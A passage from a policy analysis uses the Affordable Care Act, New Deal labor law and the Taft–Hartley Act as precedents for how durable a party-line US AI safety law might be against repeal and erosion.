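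This pattern is plausible, but three cases cannot establish it. Mayhew and Yan chose them because each had provoked a huge reaction, so they don't show how many crisis laws did not. They acknowledge that some emergency measures far outlast their emergencies, such as the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933. If the pattern holds, it applies to broad coalitions as well as to single parties. Lawmakers might pass a sweeping AI law almost unanimously in the weeks after a disaster and find a few years later that much of the country had never accepted it.

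### Why repeal is harder than passing a law

Repeal is unusual, even for laws that the other party hates. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa describes how he and Birkhead compared every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. Repeal bills were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills. Unified government only weakly predicted whether a repeal would succeed.

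Ragusa gives three reasons. The first is that repeal leaves little to bargain over. Supporters of a new law can adjust its terms or trade votes, but a repeal only restores the old policy. That helps explain why parties often promise to "repeal and replace" a law and then cannot agree on the replacement.

A law also creates groups that would lose from its repeal. Retirees, for example, defend their benefits much harder than taxpayers attack them. AI safety law would lack most of this protection. Its benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, is spread across everyone and invisible when the law works, while the companies that pay for it are few and well organized. Patashnik warns that laws with this combination are likely to run into trouble. Advocates could create some defenders, for example by requiring outside audits that give a testing industry a stake in the law. Patashnik also finds that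 laws last longer when businesses have made hard-to-reverse investments that depend on them. A developer that had rebuilt its release process around federal tests might prefer to keep the rules, especially if its competitors had to follow them too.

Ragusa's third reason is that parties defend the laws that form part of their reputation, even against changes that would improve them, because giving way would hand the other party a victory. This is an argument for making AI safety one party's cause. If Democrats had staked their reputation on it, 41 Democratic senators would have a strong motive to filibuster a repeal. A bipartisan law might have supporters in both parties, but none who would lose an election if it were repealed.

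Ragusa expects the risk of repeal to fall sharply after about ten years. An AI law passed in 2029 would therefore be most vulnerable until about 2039. If dangerous models arrive within a decade, that period includes the years when the law matters most. He also stresses that his conclusions cover only formal repeal, and that an opposing party can weaken a law through amendments, budget cuts or presidential action. In early 2025 he thought the Inflation Reduction Act, the Democrats' 2022 climate law, had a good chance of surviving the new Republican majority. It survived, although Republicans postponed its methane charge.

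## Why did the Affordable Care Act survive?

The Affordable Care Act survived mainly because Republicans had no real chance to repeal it until 2017, three years after its largest benefits began. By then, their main repeal bills would have increased the number of people without health insurance by more than 20 million. Even so, one bill came within one Senate vote of passing. Opponents have also removed large parts of the law, so the precedent is less encouraging than people who cite it sometimes suggest.

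The law opened Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, to nearly all adults earning up to 138% of the poverty line, and it subsidized private insurance on new marketplaces. Insurers could no longer turn away people who were already ill or charge them more. Under the "individual mandate", most people who went without insurance had to pay a penalty, so that healthy people would not wait until they got sick to buy it.

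### How Democrats passed it

In late 2009 Democrats had exactly the 60 Senate votes they needed to end a filibuster, so any one of their senators could stop the bill. Joe Lieberman and Ben Nelson opposed a government-run insurance plan, and the party's leaders dropped it. On 24 December the Senate passed its bill by 60 to 39. The House had already passed a different version by 220 to 215, with one Republican vote.

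The two chambers would normally have negotiated a compromise. But in January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, won a special election for a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which left Democrats with 59 votes. The House instead passed the Senate's bill as it stood, and Congress then revised it through reconciliation with a second bill, or "sidecar" (Oberlander and Weaver, 2015, *Unraveling from Within?*). The House vote on 21 March was 219 to 212, with 34 Democrats and every Republican against. The Senate passed the sidecar four days later by 56 to 43.

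The Senate had passed the rules for insurers with 60 votes, and Democrats used reconciliation only for later changes, mostly to taxes and spending. This helped the law when Republicans tried to repeal it, because they could repeal the subsidies and taxes with 51 votes but would need 60 to remove most of the rules.

### Seven years of attacks

The first serious threat came from the courts. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the individual mandate by 5 to 4, treating the penalty as a tax. According to the legal scholar Gabriel Scheffler, Chief Justice John Roberts reportedly changed his mind during the deliberations. The Court also ruled that the federal government could not threaten to withhold a state's existing Medicaid money to make the state join the expansion.

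Joining the Medicaid expansion therefore became optional, and many Republican-led states refused, although the federal government offered to pay nearly all the cost. Nineteen states had still not joined at the end of 2016, and ten had not by February 2024. Scheffler estimates that these refusals left about two million poor Americans without coverage. They earn too little to qualify for the marketplace subsidies, because Congress had assumed that Medicaid would cover them. By contrast, after Congress created Medicaid in the 1960s, all but two states joined within about four years of the first federal payments.

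In 2015 the Supreme Court considered a phrase in the law that seemed to allow subsidies only in marketplaces run by the states. About three dozen states relied on the federal marketplace, so under a literal reading millions of people would have lost their subsidies. The Court voted 6 to 3 to keep the subsidies.

Meanwhile, the House voted more than 60 times to repeal all or part of the law. Most of these bills died in the Senate. One that used reconciliation reached President Obama in January 2016, and he vetoed it. Republicans won unified government that November, and in 2017 they held four important votes on repeal:

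| Date in 2017 | Chamber | What the measure would have done | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | House | End the Medicaid expansion and the mandate, cap other Medicaid spending and change the subsidies | Passed, 217–213 |
| 25 July | Senate | Much the same as the House bill | Failed, 43–57 |
| 26 July | Senate | End the expansion, the mandate and the subsidies without a replacement | Failed, 45–55 |
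| 28 July | Senate | End the mandate but keep the expansion and the subsidies ("skinny repeal") | Failed, 49–51 |

Three Republicans, Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain, defeated skinny repeal. If any one of them had voted yes, Vice President Mike Pence could have broken the tie. The bill was much narrower than the other repeal bills, which had failed by wider margins, so calling this the vote that saved the law, as people often do, somewhat overstates its importance. Passing the bill would still have endangered the law by opening negotiations with a House that had already voted for a much larger repeal.

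Republicans then removed the mandate's penalty in their tax law of December 2017, which passed on party lines through reconciliation. Fewer people would sign up for subsidized insurance without the penalty, so the change saved the government more than $300 billion, which helped pay for the tax cuts. Economists had feared that healthy people would leave the marketplaces and drive up premiums until the system collapsed. Premiums rose somewhat, but the system did not collapse. Scheffler notes that in early 2018 less than a third of the public knew that the penalty was gone.

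The administration also stopped reimbursing insurers for discounts they had to give poorer customers. National Affairs' *What Has Become of the Affordable Care Act?* explains that this backfired because insurers raised the price of the plans that the government uses to calculate subsidies, which raised the subsidies too. Most insurers and subsidized customers ended up better off, at the taxpayer's expense.

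The end of the penalty led to one more lawsuit. Texas and other Republican-led states argued that a mandate with no penalty could not be a tax, and that the whole law had to be struck down with it. A federal judge agreed in 2018. In June 2021 the Supreme Court dismissed the case by 7 to 2, because the challengers had not shown that an unenforced mandate harmed them.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

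When Republicans regained unified government in 2025, they tightened the law's Medicaid expansion through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act but did not try to repeal the whole law. Generally from 2027, states must require many of the adults covered by the expansion to show that they spend 80 hours a month on work, study or community service. States must also check these adults' eligibility every six months instead of once a year. The Congressional Budget Office expected the act as a whole to leave 10 million more people uninsured by 2034. The act passed the Senate by 51 to 50 with the support of Murkowski, who had voted against all three of the Senate's repeal bills in 2017.

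Congress also let an increase in the marketplace subsidies expire. Democrats had passed the increase in 2021 and extended it in 2022, both times through reconciliation and with an end date. *Obamacare's popularity is the Republicans' problem* (Dionne and Keeney, 2025) reports that the increase roughly doubled participation in the marketplaces and that 74% of adults wanted to keep it. Democrats shut down the government for 43 days over the issue. Senate Republicans blocked an extension on 11 December 2025, and the increase expired at the end of the year. *ACA Subsidies Deadline* (Henderson, 2026) notes that Democrats have promised to restore it, but that the new Congress will not meet until after the 15 December deadline to sign up for coverage starting in January.

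Enrollment fell 13%, from 22.1 million in February 2025 to 19.2 million a year later. The government suggested that its crackdown on fraudulent enrollments caused the drop, according to ABC13 Houston's *Millions drop Obamacare health coverage after subsidies expire and costs rise* (2026). Covert blames higher costs in *Republicans Blocked Healthcare Subsidies—and Now More Americans Are Going Uninsured* (2026). The crackdown may explain some of the fall, but higher costs must explain a good part of it. In a survey by the health research organization KFF, *Cost Concerns and Coverage Changes* (2026), half of the people who had kept marketplace insurance said their health costs were "a lot higher". Enrollment is projected to fall again this season, according to CBS News' *ACA sign-ups expected to decline again with enrollees encountering new hurdles*.

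Dionne and Keeney argue that once voters come to appreciate a public benefit, it is almost impossible to repeal or shrink. Less than two weeks after they published this, the Affordable Care Act's extra subsidies expired. Opponents usually have to pass a bill to end a benefit, but these subsidies had an end date, so opponents only had to block a bill extending them. An AI safety law would have the same weakness if its sponsors accepted an expiry date, which they might offer to win over doubters.

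### What is left of the law

Scheffler calls the missing parts of the law its "ghosts". With the changes since he wrote, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Part of the law | Position |
|---|---|
| Ban on refusing people who are ill or charging them more | In force |
| Right to stay on a parent's insurance until age 26 | In force |
| Marketplaces and original subsidies | In force, but the later increase has expired |
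| Medicaid expansion | In force in most states, but optional and with tighter rules |
| Penalty for going without insurance | Zero since 2019 |
| Public insurance for long-term care | Repealed before it began |
| Expert board to limit Medicare spending | Repealed in 2018 |
| Tax on the most expensive employer health plans | Repealed in 2019 before it took effect |
| Taxes on insurers and medical devices | Repealed in 2019 |
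| Commission on shortages of health workers | Never funded |

The Affordable Care Act survived only in the sense that its main coverage programs and its rules for insurers still work. At the end of 2025, before the latest losses, about 45 million people had insurance through it. Most of its measures to control costs and pay for the coverage are gone. The three repealed taxes alone would have raised around $375 billion over ten years.

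Many Democrats voted to repeal those taxes and the Medicare board. Amy Klobuchar, Al Franken and Elizabeth Warren, whose states have large medical device industries, all supported ending the device tax. A party may defend a law that is central to its reputation, but apparently not every part of it. Democrats protected the benefits much more firmly than the provisions that imposed costs on organized groups.

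The commission on health workers is a small example of how a measure with support in both parties can fail inside one party's law. Because of that support, its sponsors saw no need to guarantee its money and left it to the annual spending bills. The Affordable Care Act then became so divisive that Congress never funded the commission, and its members never met. An AI testing office created by a law that one party hated could also go unfunded, even if nobody objected to testing.

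### Did the benefits create defenders?

*Policy feedback* is the way a law, once in force, creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. Franklin Roosevelt relied on it when he funded Social Security, the public pension program, with a tax on wages. He reasoned that workers who had paid in would feel entitled to their pensions, and that no politician could then take them away. Political scientists call this self-reinforcing feedback. A law can also undermine itself by imposing burdens that people resent or by failing publicly.

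For several years the Affordable Care Act seemed to be undermining its own public support. Oberlander and Weaver estimate that the number of uninsured people fell by 9 to 12 million in the first year of the law's main programs. Yet in March 2015, 47% of Americans opposed the law and only 40% favored it. The government's enrollment website had crashed at its launch in October 2013, and insurers had canceled some existing policies after Obama promised that people could keep plans they liked. Many people who gained coverage did not connect it with the law, because they received it through a private insurer or a state program. Oberlander and Weaver conclude that the law had avoided repeal until then because of the president's veto and the filibuster, not because the public had come to accept it.

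Opinion of the law changed when repeal became a real possibility. For *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2022) interviewed 1,200 adults in the autumn of 2010, including an extra 200 with low incomes, and interviewed them again every two years until 2018. People rated the law from 1 (strongly unfavorable) to 9 (strongly favorable). Returning to the same people let the researchers measure how individuals had changed, which an ordinary poll can't do because it interviews different people each time.

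Support rose in 2018, mostly among people who had been less favorable toward the law. The predicted rating among strong Republicans rose from about 3 in the earlier interviews to about 4, while strong Democrats, at around 6, moved less. People with incomes under $35,000 gained about 0.65 points more than those with higher incomes. Ratings also rose sharply among people who had seen no effect of the law on their own access to care, and by 2018 they were about as favorable as those who said it had helped them a great deal. The threat also changed how much weight people planned to give health care in choosing candidates, which increased among strong Democrats and decreased among strong Republicans.

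Mettler and colleagues attribute these changes to the threat of repeal, which they say made people notice the law and fear losing what it gave them. This is plausible, but their only measure of the threat is the year 2018, so their estimate could include the effect of anything else that changed opinion of the law between 2016 and 2018. They checked attitudes to Social Security spending and immigration, and these had not shifted in the same way. About a third of the people due for the last round of the survey did not complete it, though supporters and opponents of the law had dropped out at similar rates.

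The 2018 interviews took place more than a year after the Senate rejected repeal, so they cannot show that public support caused the rejection. Other polls, reported by Béland, Rocco and Waddan (2019) in *Policy Feedback and the Politics of the Affordable Care Act*, found that favorable views overtook unfavorable ones in January 2017 and passed 50% for the first time that June, a month before the votes. Support kept growing and reached 64% overall and 36% among Republicans in September 2025.

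The two accounts can both be true if feedback was weak while the law seemed safe and strengthened when people thought they might lose it. But the law had to last until then. Its drafters delayed the marketplaces and the Medicaid expansion until 2014, so if Republicans had won unified government in 2012, they could have used reconciliation to cancel those benefits before anyone received them.

### What decided the Senate votes

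Béland and colleagues tested whether the law's benefits influenced how senators voted on repeal. They compared the 52 Republicans by ideology, by whether their states had expanded Medicaid, and by changes in marketplace enrollment. Ideology was the most consistent predictor of their votes. Murkowski was the only Republican from an expansion state to vote against taking up repeal.

Medicaid seems to have mattered most on 26 July, when the Senate voted on repeal without a replacement. Among equally conservative Republicans, the estimated odds of a yes vote were about one-ninth as high for senators from states that had expanded Medicaid as for the rest. The estimate is very uncertain because only seven Republicans voted no, but five of them came from expansion states. The day before, the leadership had won over two of those five, Rob Portman and Shelley Moore Capito, by promising money to fight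 opioid addiction in their states.

Governors and hospitals gave these senators reasons to hesitate. Medicaid expansion had brought federal money into their states and reduced the number of patients who could not pay. Republican governors such as John Kasich of Ohio defended it, and the main associations of doctors, hospitals and nurses opposed the House bill. The directors of all 50 state Medicaid programs objected to a later bill by Lindsey Graham and Bill Cassidy, which Republican leaders dropped without a vote. The influence of these groups is hard to separate from that of voters, since both warned about the same losses.

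Republicans also had no replacement they could agree on. House leaders won over some moderates by promising that the bill would never become law. In the Senate, some conservatives opposed the first bill because it left too much of the Affordable Care Act in place. The act's design also made it harder to find a replacement. The individual mandate had come partly from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, and a Republican governor, Mitt Romney, had signed a similar law in Massachusetts. This left Republicans with few market-based alternatives to propose. Borrowing these ideas won Democrats no Republican votes in 2010, but it may have helped save the law in 2017.

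None of this explains McCain's vote against skinny repeal. Three days earlier, on 25 July, he had voted for the broad replacement bill, which would have cut Medicaid deeply. He complained mostly that the process was rushed. Béland and colleagues' simplest model, which sorts senators only by ideology, correctly predicts every vote on skinny repeal except his.

The law may therefore owe its survival partly to luck. If it had a two-in-three chance of surviving the Supreme Court in 2012 and the same chance in the Senate in 2017, it would have survived both only 44% of the time. These odds are invented, but the law is a single case that could easily have gone the other way, so it doesn't prove that party-line laws last.

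### Concessions that weakened the law

Some of the Affordable Care Act's troubles began with the bargains that got it passed. A concession that wins votes for a bill can also make the resulting law easier to undo, which Scheffler calls the trade-off between enactment and entrenchment.

The budget promises are Scheffler's clearest example. To reassure Democrats who worried about the deficit, Obama promised that the law would pay for itself and cost about $900 billion over ten years. Congress kept to this by making the subsidies smaller and delaying the main benefits, so for almost four years the law had many opponents and few people who felt they had gained from it. Congress also saved money by leaving states to pay a small share of the Medicaid expansion, but Scheffler argues that states probably could not have sued over the expansion if the federal government had paid for all of it.

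The same promises led to the failed insurance program for long-term care. The program would have collected premiums for five years before paying anyone, so it was projected to cut the deficit by about $70 billion in its first decade, just over half of the law's projected savings. But it was voluntary and open to people who were already ill, so it would have attracted those likely to need expensive care. The Obama administration gave up on it in October 2011, and Congress later repealed it.

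Democrats also bargained with industry. Drug companies agreed to $80 billion in savings and paid for advertisements supporting the law. Device makers refused to negotiate, and the law taxed their products. Once the law had passed, opponents could attack the taxes one at a time, and hardly anyone except economists defended them. Obama's veto protected them for a while, but Congress repealed them within three years after he left office.

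Most of these concessions went to Democrats and interest groups. The party still had to compromise when it acted alone, because with exactly 60 votes it needed all of its own senators. Democrats could have the same problem with AI in 2029, when a few senators from states with large AI companies might demand a weaker testing rule. If the bill had more votes than it needed, from either party, no single senator could demand so much.

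Scheffler doubts that Democrats could have avoided the problem by planning better, and perhaps no more durable version of the law could have passed. Faster and more generous benefits would have broken the budget promises, and higher costs for industry would have created stronger opposition before the vote.

### A benefit people can see

The parts of the Affordable Care Act that lasted give identifiable people something they would miss. A diabetic who can buy insurance knows she can, even if she doesn't know which law made it possible. But when an AI safety law works, voters can't see the benefit. Mettler and colleagues think few other laws would produce the reaction they found. When companies weaken technical rules, as they did with parts of the Dodd–Frank financial law, most voters don't notice.

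The part of the law most like an AI safety agency was probably its Medicare board. Fifteen experts would have proposed cuts whenever Medicare spending grew too fast, and the cuts would have taken effect unless Congress found equal savings. Doctors and hospitals lobbied against the board, and some conservatives called it a "death panel", although the law barred it from rationing care. Obama never nominated a member, and Congress abolished the board before it did anything. An AI agency could at least publish the dangerous abilities it found in models before their release, so that voters could see some of what an AI safety law prevents.

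## What became of New Deal labor law?

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, better known as the Wagner Act after the New York Democrat Robert Wagner, protected workers who wanted to form unions. Workers could see the benefits, and they had organizations ready to defend the act. Union membership rose from 11% of the workforce in 1934 to 34% in 1945, according to the history website Bunk. Yet in 1947 Congress rewrote the act over a president's veto, with the votes of most House Democrats. The right to organize survived, but unions have never managed to repeal the limits Congress added. The act is a weaker precedent for a party acting alone than it first appears, because neither the 1935 vote nor the 1947 vote followed party lines closely.

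### What the Wagner Act did

The act gave most private-sector workers the right to form unions, bargain as a group and strike. It banned five practices by employers:

- threatening or interfering with workers who organize;
- controlling or financing a union, which companies had done to keep independent unions out;
- hiring or firing people in a way that encourages or discourages union membership;
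- punishing a worker who files a complaint or testifies under the act;
- refusing to bargain with the union that the workers have chosen.

A new agency, the National Labor Relations Board, ran elections and heard complaints. If a majority of the workers in a plant voted for a union, it represented all of them. The Capital Research Center, a think tank critical of unions, notes that an employer could also accept without an election that a union had majority support. Either way, the employer had to bargain but did not have to agree to anything. If a company fired an organizer, the board could order it to rehire her with back pay and ask a federal court to enforce the order, but the board could not fine the company.

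### How it passed

Strikes, many of them violent, spread across the country in 1934, and Wagner presented his bill as a way to bring industrial peace. The elections that autumn left Democrats with 322 of the 435 House seats and 69 of the 96 Senate seats. Many of the new members stood well to the left of President Roosevelt (Who Built America?, *Labor Democratizes America, 1935–1939*). Wagner could therefore push for a vote while Roosevelt was still reluctant to endorse the bill.

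The Senate passed the National Labor Relations Act by 63 to 12 on 16 May 1935. Democrats voted 49 to 4 in favor and Republicans 12 to 8, and two senators from smaller parties also voted yes. The House passed the bill without recording individual votes, so the split among House Republicans is unknown.

The act left out farm workers, domestic servants and government employees. It also left out railroad workers, who had their own law. Historians usually explain the exclusion of farm workers by the power of southern Democrats, whose region depended on cheap Black farm labor. Rader (2023), in *Delineating Agriculture and Industry*, questions that explanation. Whatever the reason, excluding farm workers made the bill less threatening to southern landowners.

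Most southern Democrats voted for the act but had little enthusiasm for it. Only three southern senators voted no. Eugene Cox, a Georgia Democrat on the House Rules Committee, called it "the most terrible threat" yet to the division of power between the states and Washington, but he did not try to block it there. The political scientist Devin Caughey reports in *The Unsolid South* (2018) that many southerners in Congress apparently expected the Supreme Court to strike the law down, so their votes are weak evidence that they wanted it enforced.

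Many employers ignored the National Labor Relations Act until the Supreme Court upheld it, 5 to 4, in April 1937. The case concerned Jones & Laughlin, a steel company that had fired union members at a Pennsylvania plant. The majority reasoned that a strike at such a company would disrupt trade between the states, which Congress has the power to regulate.

### The reaction against unions

The winter before the ruling, workers at General Motors had occupied their factories, and these sit-down strikes spread to other companies. The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation formed in 1935, was recruiting workers across whole industries instead of by craft. Five states passed their own versions of the Wagner Act in 1937. But from 1938, Mayhew and Yan recount, about half the states moved to restrict unions, limiting picketing, boycotts, sit-down strikes and how unions collected dues.

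Opponents in Congress made less progress, because Roosevelt and his successor, Harry Truman, could veto their bills. After coal miners went on strike during the Second World War, Congress overrode Roosevelt's veto in 1943 to pass a law against wartime strikes, but the law had little effect. In 1946 Truman vetoed a stronger bill, and Congress could not override him.

That year had more strikes than any other in American history, along with inflation and shortages of food and housing. In November Republicans gained 55 seats in the House and 12 in the Senate, taking control of both. The strikes were probably not the only reason they won, since there was also a nationwide meat shortage during the campaign.

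The public had been turning against unions for most of the previous decade. *Public Opinion, Organized Labor, and the Limits of New Deal Liberalism, 1936–1945* (Schickler and Caughey, 2011) examines early opinion polls, whose samples were unrepresentative because interviewers could choose whom to question as long as they filled certain quotas. Where individual answers survived, Schickler and Caughey weighted them to match the population by characteristics such as region, sex and occupation.

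In an October 1941 poll, 59% of respondents wanted unions to have less power, 30% wanted no change and 11% wanted them to have more. Even among Roosevelt voters outside the South, 49% wanted unions to have less. Republicans and conservative southerners could therefore use the issue to split the Democrats. Some of the hostility may reflect the pollsters' wording, since questions about strikes often offered a ban as the only remedy. But the results were similar across many questions, including open-ended ones.

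The public still favored most New Deal programs and had not rejected unions as such. Caughey reports that, on average, 64% of white southerners still said they favored labor unions in the 1940s. People objected more to particular practices, above all rules that made union membership a condition of having a job. In a January 1947 Gallup poll, only 8% of Americans favored the *closed shop*, in which an employer hires only union members. Another 18% favored the *union shop*, in which new employees must join after being hired, and 66% wanted neither.

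### Why southern Democrats changed sides

In *Was the South Pivotal?*, Katznelson and Mulroy traced how southern Democrats voted from 1933 to 1952. They defined the South as the 17 states that required racial segregation, and compared the percentage of southern Democrats who voted yes with the percentages of Republicans and of other Democrats who did. For example, if 80% of southern Democrats, 90% of Republicans and 30% of other Democrats vote for a bill, the southerners are 10 points from the Republicans and 50 from the other Democrats.

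Southern Democrats mostly voted with their party on labor in the first four years of the New Deal. In the House, they voted more closely with Republicans on 71% of labor votes in 1937–38 and 90% in 1939–40. By 1945–46, southern senators were also siding with Republicans on most labor votes. Each Congress held fairly few labor votes, so the exact percentages matter less than the speed of the change.

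Sean Farhang and Ira Katznelson argue in *The Southern Imposition* (2005) that southern Democrats at first treated labor as an ordinary party issue, but by the 1940s saw it mainly as a question of whether segregation would survive. The CIO organized Black and white workers together and supported civil rights, which threatened both the South's low wages and its racial order. Most Black southerners could not vote for politicians who might have welcomed the CIO. In polls that Caughey cites, 58% of southern whites would have opposed a CIO-backed candidate in 1938, and 82% in 1944. Elsewhere the figure rose only from 51% to 61%.

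Caughey thinks this explanation is largely right but incomplete. Rural voters and Republican legislators outside the South also turned against unions, and southern Democrats became more conservative on economic policy generally, a change that appeared first on labor.

Most of the change came from members who stayed in office. Between 80% and 90% of southern Democrats continued from one Congress to the next, so new members can explain only a small part of the change. Lyndon Johnson, a young congressman from Texas, began as a loyal New Deal supporter. He moved to the right after a liberal colleague from a neighboring district lost his primary in 1938, and he liked to say that there was "nothing more useless than a dead liberal". In 1947 he voted for the Taft–Hartley Act.

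A law can therefore lose its majority even when its supporters keep their seats. Senators who vote for mandatory AI testing in 2029 might turn against it if the first company that had to cancel a product launch were the largest employer in their state.

### What Taft–Hartley changed

The new Republican majority made labor law one of its priorities. Senator Robert Taft of Ohio and Representative Fred Hartley of New Jersey led the effort. Their act amended the Wagner Act without repealing it:

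| Subject | Wagner Act, 1935 | Taft–Hartley Act, 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to organize | Workers may join a union and strike | Kept, with a right not to take part |
| Elections | Workers can vote a union in | Kept, and workers can also vote it out |
| Unfair practices | Five bans, all on employers | Kept, with new bans on unions |
| Employers' opinions | No explicit protection | Employers may argue against a union if they make no threats or promises |
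| Closed shop | Legal | Illegal |
| Union shop | Legal | Legal if workers approve it by vote, but states may ban it |
| Dangerous strikes | No special procedure | The president can ask a court to stop a strike for up to 80 days |
| The labor board | Three members | Five members, and a separate general counsel who decides which cases to bring |

The new bans on unions included one on secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one company to stop dealing with another. Unions also had to bargain in good faith. Supervisors lost their protection under the law, and union officers had to swear they were not Communists if they wanted to use the board. Congress dropped the required vote on union shops in 1951 and replaced the Communist oath in 1959.

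Unions came to hate Section 14(b) more than any other clause. It allows states to pass *right-to-work laws*, which forbid any contract that makes union membership a condition of employment. Under these laws, a worker can pay nothing to a union that must still represent her, whereas in other states a union and an employer can agree that everyone in a plant must help pay for the union. Unions say the laws let people benefit without contributing, while supporters say nobody should have to pay a private organization to keep a job.

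Section 14(b) mostly confirmed what states were already doing. Five states passed right-to-work laws between 1944 and 1946, and nine more did in 1947. The Wagner Act had not clearly forbidden such laws. Congress hardly discussed the clause, which took up no more than 1% or 2% of the words in the Taft–Hartley debates that Mayhew and Yan read.

The amendment turned out to be very important. By 2023, 26 states had right-to-work laws. Mayhew and Yan cite research estimating that such laws reduce the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 percentage points, presumably because weaker unions have less money and fewer volunteers for campaigns. The amendment therefore weakened the people most likely to defend the original law, an example of policy feedback working against it. An AI safety law could have a similar weakness if a small change, such as making outside audits optional, destroyed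 the auditing industry that had an interest in keeping the rules.

### The votes to override Truman

Truman vetoed the Taft–Hartley Act on 20 June 1947. The House overrode him the same day by 331 to 83, and the Senate did so three days later by 68 to 25. The South here means the 11 states of the former Confederacy:

| Group | To override | To sustain the veto |
|---|---|---|
| House Republicans | 225 | 11 |
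| House Democrats | 106 | 71 |
| Senate Republicans | 48 | 3 |
| Senate Democrats from the South | 17 | 4 |
| Other Senate Democrats | 3 | 18 |

A member of the American Labor Party cast the remaining House vote against the override. Most southern Democrats in the House supported the act.

Republicans could not have overridden the veto alone. With 93 senators voting, an override took 62 votes. Republicans cast 48, so they needed 14 Democrats. Only three Democrats from outside the South voted to override, so at least 11 of the 14 had to be southerners. In the House, Republicans needed 51 Democrats and got more than twice as many.

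The need for two-thirds of each chamber probably also protected the core of the Wagner Act. The House had first passed a harsher bill, and the final version was closer to the Senate's. A bill that abolished the labor board might have lost some of the Democratic votes Republicans needed. Polls suggest it would also have gone further than most voters wanted.

### Why repeal failed

Truman campaigned in 1948 on repealing Taft–Hartley and won, and Democrats regained both chambers. Most observers expected repeal to succeed. It did not need a two-thirds vote, because Truman would sign it. But a majority in each chamber of the new Congress had voted for the act in 1947, and they did not change their minds.

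The administration quietly supported a compromise from Hugo Sims, a liberal Democrat from South Carolina. His bill would have removed the limits on union-security agreements, such as the union shop, while keeping employers' freedom to argue against unions, the president's power to seek court orders against strikes, and the non-Communist oath. It won some southern votes, but many of labor's strongest supporters refused to back it because they wanted a better bill. The House rejected it by 211 to 183. If 15 members had switched sides, it would have passed. Similar efforts failed in the Senate. Caughey thinks labor's refusal to compromise hurt it badly, because its chances were arguably never as good again.

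AI safety groups that rejected preemption in 2026 also bet that they could get a better law later. Their bet may be more reasonable, since public concern about AI seems to be growing, while support for labor's position on compulsory membership was already weak in 1949. But the unions had a friendly president and a new majority, and waiting still did not help them.

Their next good opportunity came in 1965. Democrats held 68 Senate seats and 295 House seats, and Johnson, now president, asked Congress to repeal Section 14(b) of the act he had once supported, a much narrower aim than repealing all of Taft–Hartley. The House agreed in July by 221 to 203. In the Senate, the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, led a filibuster, and in October supporters of repeal lost a vote to end it by 45 to 47. They tried again in February 1966 and won 51 votes to 48, short of both the two-thirds they needed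 and the 60 votes required today.

The defenders of Taft–Hartley won in 1949 because unions lacked a House majority for a bill they would accept. In 1965 unions had a House majority and probably a Senate majority, but the filibuster protected the existing law. The filibuster would make an amendment that weakened an AI safety law as hard to repeal as the law itself.

### Did a party-line law last?

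Twelve of the 20 Republican senators who voted on the Wagner Act supported it, so it was not a party-line law. Democrats had enough seats to pass it without Republican votes, so it is fair to credit the act to Democratic power. But its history cannot show how well a law survives when the other party opposes it almost unanimously from the start.

The parties reversed roles on Taft–Hartley. Republicans led the effort, and 60% of the House Democrats who voted on the veto override supported it. By then, the most important division was between southern Democrats and the rest of their party. This would have been hard to predict from the party votes in 1935, because southern Democrats had voted for the Wagner Act even though they disliked much of what it might do.

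The history does support the more limited claim that a party with a very large majority can pass an ambitious law during a crisis, and that the law's central part can survive a strong reaction. Congress made no major changes to the Wagner Act for 12 years, including 10 after the Supreme Court upheld it. In that time millions of workers joined unions, and employers got used to bargaining with them. An AI law that lasted 12 years in its original form would cover most of the period that worries people who expect dangerous models soon.

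The labor board's design may also have helped. Its members serve staggered terms, so each new president can gradually change its majority. Mayhew and Yan think this has made the law easier for both parties to accept, because each can move the board's rulings in its direction without repealing the law. The same arrangement could make an AI testing agency less likely to be abolished. But its rules would loosen whenever the less cautious party was in power, and that matters more if a single release can cause a catastrophe.

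### A law that stopped changing

Congress has made no major change to the general rules on organizing since 1959, and each side has blocked the other's attempts. In October 1977 the House passed a bill to speed up union elections and strengthen penalties, but in 1978 its Senate supporters never got more than 58 of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. In 1996 President Clinton vetoed a Republican bill that would have given companies more freedom to set up committees of workers and managers.

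In *The Ossification of American Labor Law* (2002), the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund argues that labor law has been cut off from most of the ways laws usually adapt. Congress is deadlocked, and the courts have interpreted the federal law as overriding most state and local rules on the same subject. Wisconsin, for example, refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not add this penalty to the federal ones. Yet Section 14(b) lets a state ban union shops, so states have more freedom to weaken unions than to protect them.

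Companies have meanwhile adapted to the law. An employer that illegally fires an organizer may have to pay her lost wages years later, minus whatever she earned elsewhere, which can cost much less than dealing with a union. The board is also vulnerable, and lost its quorum in 2025 after President Trump fired one of its members. In 2024, 5.9% of private-sector workers belonged to a union, compared with 32% of public employees, whom the Wagner Act does not cover and whose rights depend largely on state law. The law's ossification cannot explain the whole gap, because private employers, unlike cities, face competition and can move or close a plant. But the private-sector rate is now well below the 11% of all workers who belonged to unions the year before the act passed.

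A frontier AI law could become outdated in a few years instead of a few decades, and if it also overrode state rules, nobody could easily fix it. Sponsors could reduce this risk by letting an agency update the tests and by setting a minimum standard that states may exceed. Republicans objected to agency updates in the 2026 Senate talks, and letting states exceed the federal standard would remove much of what Republicans and the companies hope to gain from a federal law.

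## Why has US climate policy been so hard to pass and keep?

Congress has never put a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions. The most serious attempt failed in 2010, when Democrats disagreed among themselves and too few Republicans joined them to make up for the lost votes. Presidents then relied on regulations, and in 2022 Democrats passed a law that consisted mostly of subsidies. Republicans have since undone the most important regulations and many of the subsidies. This history supports the fear that AI safety policy would be harder to keep if one party owned the issue. It gives less support to the fear that such policy would be harder to pass, because Congress also failed to limit emissions when neither party owned the climate issue.

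### Before the parties split

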